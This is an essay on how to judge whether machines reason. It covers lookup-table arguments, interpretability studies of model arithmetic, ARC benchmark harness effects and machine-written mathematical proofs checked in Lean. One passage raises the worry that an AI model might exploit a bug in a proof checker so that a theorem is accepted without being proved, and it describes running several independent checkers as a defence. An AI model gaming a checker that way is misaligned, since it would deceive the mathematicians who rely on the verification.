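For some claims, the method is irrelevant. If somebody says that no machine can beat the world chess champion, a win by brute calculation refutes them, because they didn't specify how the machine had to win. The claim that machines cannot reason does concern the method, because reasoning is a way of arriving at an answer. A machine that copied the answer from a key would not refute it.

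The method also matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the next answer. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. A score of 95% on a diagnostic benchmark wouldn't be enough reason to trust the model's diagnosis, because the model could have relied on shortcuts. Its record on similar patients would be a better guide, but she can't tell which patients are similar until she knows the disease. If she knew how the model had reached its diagnosis, she could judge whether that method should work for this patient.

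### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses sensibly without thinking. Its programmers start with every string of sentences that somebody could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. They keep the strings that read as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense, and record them on tape.

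When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue for an hour, whatever the judge types. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark beforehand.

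Block considers the objection that nobody could build his machine. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that this doesn't matter, because he is arguing against people who, inspired by Turing, defined intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. A definition has to hold in every imaginable case, so one imaginable exception refutes it, even if nobody could build that exception.

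The reply works against the definition, but it also limits how a sceptic can use the machine. If a real program talks sensibly with strangers for an hour, it isn't Block's machine, because its memory can't hold more than a minuscule fraction of the strings. The same reasoning applies to arithmetic. A table of all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, which fits easily on a phone, but a table for ten-digit numbers would need nearly 10²⁰. If a small model reliably adds random ten-digit numbers, we can conclude without looking inside it that it isn't looking up whole answers.

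This rules out only a pure table. Block suggests that a smaller set of stored conversations, combined with some tricks, might do as well as an ordinary person. He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. A mixture of memory and tricks is a much more realistic rival explanation for a machine's success than a complete table. Questions designed to defeat the tricks can test this explanation.

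*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, and that its inner processes do not matter. Block mentions two behavioural weaknesses in his replies to objections. The machine knows nothing that happened after the programmers made the tape, and every tape runs out eventually. But a castaway who has had no news for 25 years can still be intelligent, and people cannot talk for ever either. Neither weakness would reveal the machine to a judge who had only an hour.

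### "It is only predicting the next word"

There is a counterargument from computer science. One task reduces to another if anyone with a machine for the second could use it to do the first with little extra work. According to this argument, if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which of them a machine is "really" doing.

Saying that a language model only predicts what comes after "36 + 59 =" in a text full of correct sums doesn't show that it isn't adding. Someone could add with a perfect predictor of such texts by typing in a sum and reading the prediction, and could predict the texts with an adding machine by doing the sums. Similarly, a pocket calculator can add even though it only changes voltages.

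*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on Alexander's blog, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing what training rewards from what happens inside the trained model. Evolution favoured human brains that helped people survive and reproduce, but people doing a maths problem aren't thinking about reproduction. The post's example from a language model is predicting where a line of text will break. Researchers at Anthropic found that its model Claude tracks its place in the line as a position on a curve in six dimensions, and in effect rotates such curves to compare quantities. The model is literally predicting the next word here, and it does so by something like measurement.

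The reduction argument is much weaker when the two tasks match only on the cases tested so far. Kevin might be judging his vases by age or by wear, and a single well-kept forgery would show which. It then makes sense to ask which he is really doing, because the answer predicts what he will say about the next vase. Most serious doubts about machines are like this, since two descriptions of a complicated ability rarely match in every case.

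The argument also concerns tasks, and leaves open who deserves credit for doing them. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. His chess is brilliant, but it is no evidence of his intelligence, because he only passes on the grandmasters' moves. Taking the grandmasters away would expose Jones, but taking the programmers away would not expose Block's machine, because they finished their work before the conversation began.

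A tester can check the complaint that a machine is "only doing Y" rather than X if Y would sometimes give different answers from X. If Y is just a lower-level description of X, such as multiplying matrices, the complaint is empty. If Y is a different method that would always give the same answers, like Ned Block's imagined lookup table of stored replies, evidence that the machine uses it counts only against claims about the method.

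### Asking for the rule

The simplest way to find out how somebody solved a problem is to ask. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using 480 puzzles built around 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are similar to, but easier than, those in ARC-AGI-1, a well-known test of abstract reasoning on which AI models had overtaken people.

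Three models had to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words. In the main comparison they received each grid as a table of digits, one for each colour, and could run Python code. The human results came from an earlier study in which people saw pictures. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit. To check the sorting, four of the researchers separately classified the same 192 rules, and pairs agreed on about 85% of them on average.

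| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of colours and should return the middle one. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occurred least often and take the one with the second-smallest code number. This gave the right answer, but the code numbers were arbitrary, so the rule could fail with a different numbering. A score that counts this answer as abstract reasoning is too high.

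The comparison with people is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. If none of those rules captured the intended idea, the share of people's correct grids with rules that missed it would rise to about a quarter, close to o3's share. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People might also have used number patterns if they had seen digits instead of pictures, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues answer that they are challenging the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction. They are right to challenge it, because o3 slightly outscored people even though more than a quarter of its correct grids came with a rule that missed the intended idea.

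Even without those answers, o3 solved roughly half of all the puzzles with rules that seem to capture the intended idea, so it would be wrong to say that it relied on shortcuts alone.

Accuracy could also understate what the models were able to do. Given the puzzles as pictures, o3 produced the correct grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. Gemini's figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they knew the rule but got the grid wrong. Formatting hid some successes too. Without Python, Claude scored 60.2% on the digit version, but counting correct grids with stray brackets or commas raises that to 72.5%.

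Newer models, which Beger and colleagues did not test, have replaced all three, so the percentages describe models of 2025. Even for those models they describe tendencies, because when the researchers ran a sample of puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time for only a little over half of the puzzles.

A stated rule is also weaker evidence than it looks. The grids matched the stated rules more than 90% of the time, which shows that the rules described the answers, but not that the models used the rules to find them. A model could reach a grid in some other way and then compose a rule to fit. Anthropic has raised the same question about Claude's written reasoning. When its researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught at school, but they had found that the model used a different method internally.

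### How language models add

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, added 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal steps using parts that are easier to interpret, then worked out which parts influenced which others. Two pathways ran in parallel. One used stored associations to estimate that the answer was around 92, and the other used only the last digits of the two numbers to compute that the answer ended in 5. Together these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

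Claude's addition relies partly on memory, but so does people's, since children memorize single-digit sums before they learn to carry. Block's machine would have stored "36 + 59 = 95" as a whole, whereas Claude combined two pieces of information, neither of which was enough alone.

Other researchers have found a more geometrical method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models whose internal workings anyone can inspect, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent a number partly as its position on a line and partly as the positions of hands on several clocks, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 places. On a clock with *T* places, the number *a* corresponds to the angle 2π*a*/*T*. To add *b*, the model turns the hand further:

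2π*a*/*T* + 2π*b*/*T* = 2π(*a* + *b*)/*T*

For 36 + 59, the hand on the ten-place clock starts at 6, moves nine places and stops at 5. The hand on the hundred-place clock stops at 95. The hundred-place clock would be enough if the model could read it precisely, but neighbouring numbers such as 94 and 95 are in almost the same position. The ten-place clock easily separates 94 from 95 but can't distinguish 95 from 85, so the answer is identified by using both clocks together.

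A pattern inside a model may have no effect on what the model does, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the line-and-clocks pattern did. They gave GPT-J, one of the three models, a sum with the wrong first number, then overwrote its internal record of that number with the pattern for the right one. This pushed the model towards the right answer almost as strongly as copying in the complete record for the right number (7.2 against 8.3 on their scale). A formula with the same number of terms but no clocks scored only 3.1. The pattern had no such effect when they fitted it to numbers in a scrambled order.

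In a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, models add by using many separate rules of thumb rather than a single method. The two accounts may disagree less than they seem to, because a part of the model that handles only the ten-place clock is in effect following a rule of thumb about last digits.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It neither recalls a memorised answer nor counts around a twelve-place clock, although the clock would have been a natural method because Llama represents the months in a circle. It uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

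The best evidence comes from transplanting part of a model's internal state from one problem into another. Feucht and colleagues took part of Llama's state while it worked on a question about months and put it into an unrelated addition problem. More than 60% of the time, the model then printed the sum they had predicted, such as 14 for six months after August, the eighth month (or sometimes 114, for reasons that aren't clear). It never printed a month. If Llama had recalled "February" directly from the question, its internal state would not have contained a 14 to transplant.

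The transplants also showed that Llama often added correctly even when its final answer was wrong. It got 82% of the month questions right when the interval was no longer than a year, and most of its mistakes came when it had to continue past December. For questions it got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the transplanted state still produced the right sum 63% of the time. Llama could add 10 and 20 but often failed to turn 30 into June. A tester who looked only at the answers might have concluded that it couldn't add.

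Millière and Rathkopf describe a related case in which a small network had already learned a general method for clock arithmetic but still gave wrong answers, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. The errors continued until further training removed the memorised answers.

These results refute the claim that language models can only recall sums, at least for these models and for small numbers. They provide little evidence about ten-digit sums, which nobody examined here. A model can also compute sums and still be unreliable. GPT-J and Llama both seem to use a clock-like method, but GPT-J got only 80.5% of the two-digit sums right, against 98.0% for Llama.

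Evidence from inside a model also has weaknesses. The tracing used on Claude covers one answer at a time and only approximates the original computation. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a meaningful-looking pattern that contributes nothing to the model's behaviour, which is why the overwriting and the transplants matter so much. A model may also have more than one way of doing the same thing. Queloz and Beckmann describe cases in which researchers suppressed one part of a model and other parts compensated. So if someone disables a suspected shortcut and the score doesn't drop, the model may have a sound method or a second shortcut.

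### Does an unfamiliar method count?

Millière and Rathkopf hold that what matters is whether a machine's method is general. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a machine lacks an ability if it goes about the task differently from a person. For example, a sceptic might say that adding by turning the hands of several clocks isn't really addition, only a trick that gives the same results. But a general procedure could handle new sums, however strange it looked to us, while a giant table of sums would fail on any sum it left out.

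Block agrees with them here, although people often cite his machine as a reason to distrust everything that isn't human. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but think by quite different means, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument excludes one kind of process without requiring any particular one.

By this standard, the clocks count as addition. So do the binary circuits in a calculator, which don't resemble school arithmetic either.

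It also gives a better way to judge the rules in the grid puzzles. Claude's rule about code numbers was bad because it depended on something arbitrary, and it would have been just as bad if a person had thought of it. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini proposed to erase any magenta cell that touched a black area reaching the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues cite this as a less abstract substitute for the intended idea. But tracing a path to the edge is a sound way to find out whether something is outside, and computer programs often do it. Gemini's version is faulty because it would miss the centre of a solid magenta block, where only the outer cells touch black. One can find that fault without asking how a person would have solved the puzzle.

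Requiring a machine to use a human method is fair when the claim is about human methods. ARC's designer, François Chollet, based it on ideas about objects, numbers and space that he took to be close to innate in people, and he wanted it to measure humanlike intelligence. People who work alongside a machine may also want it to generalise as they would, so that they can predict its mistakes. A model that solves ARC puzzles by a method people don't use doesn't refute "machines cannot reason as people do". It may still refute "machines cannot reason", and a sceptic can't defend that broader claim just by showing that the model's method isn't human.

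### What else should come with the ability

Researchers have found mechanisms for addition and for recalling particular facts, but not for reasoning in general. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, concludes that evidence from models' internals is still too fragmentary to support claims about such broad abilities. He proposes returning to the nomological network, an idea that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. A nomological network is a theory that gives a word like "reasoning" its meaning by connecting it to particular tasks and to other abilities. A test measures reasoning only if its results fit those connections.

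Psychologists already have a theory of this kind for human reasoning. It links reasoning to tasks such as continuing a number sequence or judging whether a conclusion follows, and to related abilities such as working memory. Freiesleben wants testers to write down such a network of links before they build a benchmark. Someone who says that a model can reason would then be committed to further predictions, for instance that a model good at grid puzzles will also do well at sequences and logical arguments.

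Without Python, o3 scored 77.1% on grid puzzles given as digits and 5.6% on those given as pictures. A theory that connected puzzle scores only to reasoning would predict similar scores for both, so that theory is wrong. A better theory would include visual perception as a separate ability and predict that o3 can often identify the rule for a picture it fails to complete, as Beger and colleagues found.

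The available theories describe people and may not fit machines. Freiesleben thinks they are a sensible place to start, because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense, but he accepts that abilities may go together differently in machines. Queloz and Beckmann give a reason to expect this. A person who can explain something can usually also apply it, while a language model may use separate mechanisms for the two. If a model solves the puzzles but fails the sequences, it may lack reasoning, or the human theory may not fit it. The failure alone doesn't show which, but it does show that we shouldn't infer that a model can do the sequences because it can solve the puzzles.

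Sceptics have to meet the same requirement. If "machines cannot reason" is compatible with a machine succeeding at every task in the network, it is no longer a claim about what machines can do.

### Which system solved the games?

An answer often comes from a model together with its harness (the code that runs it), and people can disagree about which of the two supplied the method.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests machines on unfamiliar two-dimensional games without telling them the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

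The gap was even wider for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. With OpenAI's harness, the model scored 99.9%. Constantin (2026) drew the conclusion in her title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to two settings. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available as it played. The other, compaction, condenses a long history so that the model can continue. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The settings let the model remember what it has worked out without giving it a solution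 to any game, much as pen and paper help a student who can't finish a long calculation in her head.

Dividing the credit between model and harness makes little sense. Replacing the harness raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points, but a harness without a model would score nothing, and the newer model did better than the older one in the same standard harness. The harness would deserve most of the credit, however, if someone had written strategies for these games into it. A tester can check for this by reading the code, or by putting a much weaker model into the same harness and seeing how far the score falls.

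The 100% score refutes the claim that no existing AI system can learn to play these games. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it also shows that GPT-6.2 Astra has this ability, provided the harness supplies memory and not answers, because one working setup is enough. It doesn't refute the claim that the model can't learn the games without that memory.

The 70.3% score refutes a different claim, that the model can make progress only with software adapted to it. It also counts against any claim that GPT-6.2 Astra masters the games in every harness. It is better for comparing models from different companies because the conditions are the same for all of them. The 100% score is more relevant to a customer who will use the model with OpenAI's own settings.

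*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using a system that runs offline and whose code is public. Anyone can inspect how much the code around the model contributes to the result, which outsiders cannot do for OpenAI's models.

Neither of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores shows how it learns a game. ARC Prize published some evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which kept compact symbolic notes as it played, on details such as the lengths of a mechanism's parts and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who had argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world, welcomed this. He added that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that too little is known about how the system works. The notes could help answer him, because a tester could change one, for example by swapping the descriptions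 of two controls, and see whether the model then makes the mistakes that would follow from the false note.

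## New results that can be checked on their own

If a machine proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, mathematicians can check every step of the written proof without trusting the machine or its developer. This leaves less to argue about than how a machine learned to play a game. Mathematicians also don't need to know the machine's success rate, because earlier failures don't affect a correct proof. Luck is not a serious explanation for a long proof, and neither is memory, provided that nobody had already written the proof down.

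One correct proof of a previously unproved theorem is enough to refute "machines cannot prove new theorems", unless the speaker means that machines cannot do it reliably. Someone still has to verify that the proof is correct, that it proves the intended theorem, that nobody had proved the theorem before, and that the machine did the work.

### What a proof checker checks

Experts can check a short proof by reading it, but they can easily miss a mistake in a long one. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof reduces every step to the axioms and the basic rules of logic, and that a computer usually checks each step. Writing one used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof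 of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The achievement was in translation, since Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s.

The most popular system among mathematicians for checking proofs by computer is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from something the kernel has already accepted. If the author writes that a difficult step follows by "standard arguments", the kernel rejects the proof.

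The kernel does not check whether a formal theorem means what its readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of writing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the statement that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. The formal statement is false, although it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

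Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover that mistake. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a theorem too easy to prove. Suppose a formal statement begins by assuming a number that is both greater than 2 and less than 2. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the kernel would accept a proof of whatever came next. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned about such contradictory assumptions and about provers who add their own axioms, each of which, in his view, makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

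A human expert can usually check a formal statement quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. A wrong definition would probably have left a group off the list, making the theorem false and a proof impossible.

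Sometimes the formal theorem is correct but is not the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could still have thought it did.

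The kernel can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that a model might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. He has not seen a model do this without being asked to. The usual protection is to export the finished proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

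### Ten problems that were already solved

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of more than a thousand problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution.

The proofs were correct, but people had written them, so the announcement was not a counterexample to "machines cannot prove new theorems". It was quite good evidence against the claim that language models are no use for searching the mathematical literature, since GPT-5 had found papers that the list's maintainer had missed.

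Early in 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more careful study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They ran their system on 700 problems that Bloom's list marked as open, and human experts graded 200 of its candidate solutions. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős evidently meant. Most of the correct solutions relied on a loophole in the wording. The literature already contained solutions to 8 of the 13 problems, so only 5 of the solutions seemed to be new.

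Five new solutions, though they cover less than 1% of the problems tried, are enough to refute the claim that machines can only retrieve proofs. Feng and colleagues also suspected that the problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult.

Recombination, in which the solver puts known results or methods together in a new way, falls between retrieving a proof and inventing one. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved another statement from the list, number 281, with a new argument. A reader then pointed out that the statement followed from two theorems that were decades old, so anybody who knew both could easily have proved it.

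That same month, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for Erdős problem 728, and another AI system, Aristotle, translated it into Lean. Before that, people had to settle what Erdős meant, because his wording allowed trivial answers. This is a better counterexample than the ten from October, although "no earlier solution" can only mean that a search has not found one.

### First Proof

Nobody needs to search the literature if the people who set a problem have just solved it and kept the solution secret. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians tried this in a project called First Proof. They published ten questions from their own research with encrypted answers, and released the answers a week later. Public models solved two of the ten when the organisers ran them, and AI systems solved at least six across all entrants.

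The larger number is weaker evidence of what machines can do, because anyone could take part with as much human help as they liked, and the organisers neither checked how much help they had nor formally graded the answers. The organisers changed this in a second batch, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*.

Each of the ten new problems had a human proof of at most eight pages that had never been public. The contributors wrote down beforehand what was new in their proofs and how long the proofs had taken. They also tried the problems on several leading models for up to half an hour, and no model solved any of them.

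The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves. Each received the problems once and had 24 hours to return finished papers, with no further help. About 30 experts graded the papers under code names, with two or three referees for each. A paper passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning that a specialist could fix any error without the correction needing review.

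The systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university harnesses, which call public models many times. The table lists each system's cost and its results on the first two problems.

| System | Main model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | pass | pass | $3,186 for nine problems |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | pass | pass | $4,799 |
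| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | the same, with one prompt per problem | pass | pass | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | fail | fail | about $1,014 |

Momus had technical faults during its run, so its failures are weak evidence about the underlying model. On the third problem, ProofCouncil passed, while the referees rejected the papers from Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil spent $712 on the problem and ChatGPT spent $16. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a harness can improve on its base model, but at a considerable price.

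At least one of the four systems produced a passing paper on seven of the ten problems. On two more, a system produced a paper that needed major revisions, and on the last, in geometry, no system made substantial progress. The total of seven counts the best of four attempts at each problem, chosen by referees who could tell a good paper from a bad one, so a mathematician who paid for a single run could expect fewer passing papers.

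The second problem distinguishes retrieval from recombination unusually well. Richard Schwartz had proved several years earlier that a paper Möbius band, a strip with a half twist and its ends joined, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he posed a similar question about bands made of triangles that change shape in a particular way, so that citing his theorem would not be enough. Momus cited it anyway, and the referees rejected its paper. The three other systems adapted his proof to the new setting and passed, though some reused his terminology and even his labels without crediting him. Schwartz had written that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed", but none of the three produced one.

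Adapting a difficult proof is real mathematics, so the three passes refute the claim that machines can only repeat proofs. But Schwartz thought that a good graduate student who knew his paper could adapt the proof fairly quickly, while someone who did not know it might need years. The passes are therefore poor evidence that the systems could have found his central idea.

The fifth problem is better evidence of a new argument. It asks whether a certain randomly disturbed equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Three specialists had taken four to five weeks to answer it, combining expertise that none of them had alone. One system solved it by a different method, which impressed the referees.

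A paper could pass without settling the question. The third problem is to find the values of a probability *p* for which a certain inequality holds. The contributors suspect that it holds for every *p* up to 1/3, but their solution proves it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for *p* = 1/*k* and, for *k* ≥ 6, for *p* = 2/*k*, which seems to be new. It missed a connection with an older conjecture that would also have given the contributors' result.

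A reader who could not check the mathematics would have had trouble telling the failed papers from the good ones, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on such a system. Referees repeatedly found papers that explained the routine steps in detail but were vague about the hardest one. Some papers cited articles for results that the articles did not contain. Moonshot's paper on the third problem relied on a claim that the referees disproved with a counterexample, and on the first problem, Momus tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer.

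### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out, equals zero only on one vertical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim every year to have proved the hypothesis and are almost always wrong.

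On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper, because a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had worked through the questions in Buzzard's blog post, starting with whether the formal statement was the right one. In ordinary notation it says:

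if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(*s*) = 1/2

Re(*s*) is the real part of the complex number *s*, its horizontal position. The exceptions are −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the true zeta function has no value at *s* = 1. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that people had added this statement to Mathlib long before the proof existed, so nobody could have written it to suit the proof.

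Dozens of people then compiled the code and got the same exported file. Two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and the two matched. The communities also looked for hidden assumptions and ran several checkers on the export. Sutherland (2026) lists each result and publishes the files in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

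One of the checkers was Breitner's con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) points out that Claude wrote con-leche's kernel. Lean's official kernel and several checkers by other programmers also accepted the proof, which answers the objection that Claude had marked its own work.

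Confidence in the proof has grown since. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels accepted it.

People still do not fully understand the argument. Rubinstein has been writing a readable account with the help of AI models, but his 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses. This doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it means the proof gives little support to the claim that AI can now explain mathematics to mathematicians.

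A human attempt at the same problem shows the value of a formal proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, records that a 940-page draft by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo appeared online on the same day as Alpöge's code. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Because Lean had checked Alpöge's proof, nobody had to read its 17 million lines to know that it had no such problems.

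Earlier AI successes on famous problems left a doubt that the company had picked a problem that happened to suit machines from many that its model failed on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that this explanation no longer works because people had for three decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. Naming a target beforehand does guard against cherry-picking, but we cannot infer from one theorem what share of open problems such a collaboration would solve.

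### An answer that experts did not expect

The method taught in schools for multiplying two tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ multiplications, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n*^2.81 operations, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent cannot go below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

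AI has now proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by at least about 4.76 when *n* is large. Maier (2026) explains the two halves of the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A paper that OpenAI released on 2 October proved that the exponent is at most 9/4 when the entries are complex numbers. A second, released on 24 November, proved that it is at least 9/4 for entries from any number system.

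The second proof works by contradiction. If a faster method existed, it could repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. A separate argument shows that such networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so the faster method cannot exist.

People checked the first half by finding their own proofs. Rafael Pass gave an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind. Shpilka (2026) wrote an *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. This kind of check is slower than checking a proof in Lean, but it helps mathematicians understand the result.

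The second half has a Lean proof, whose statement differs slightly from the paper's. The Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication, while the paper's theorem also allows division. The gap is small, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent in infinite number systems. The paper also proves a minimum number of multiplications or divisions for tables of any given size, which the Lean code does not cover. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself reported in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that two checkers had accepted its rebuild of Lean code behind the lower bound.

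The result is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat what experts have written, because a model that only repeated the literature would have given 2 as the probable exponent.

A checked result is no evidence that the next machine-written proof will be right. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three other papers from its October release after somebody found a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof. Nobody can work out an error rate for the 722 papers until people have checked the rest.

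### Where the seeds came from

A result can be easy to check without being a proof. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the traffic on the internet, and widely used American standards for it contain some long numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency supplied them without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create curves it could secretly break.

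In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

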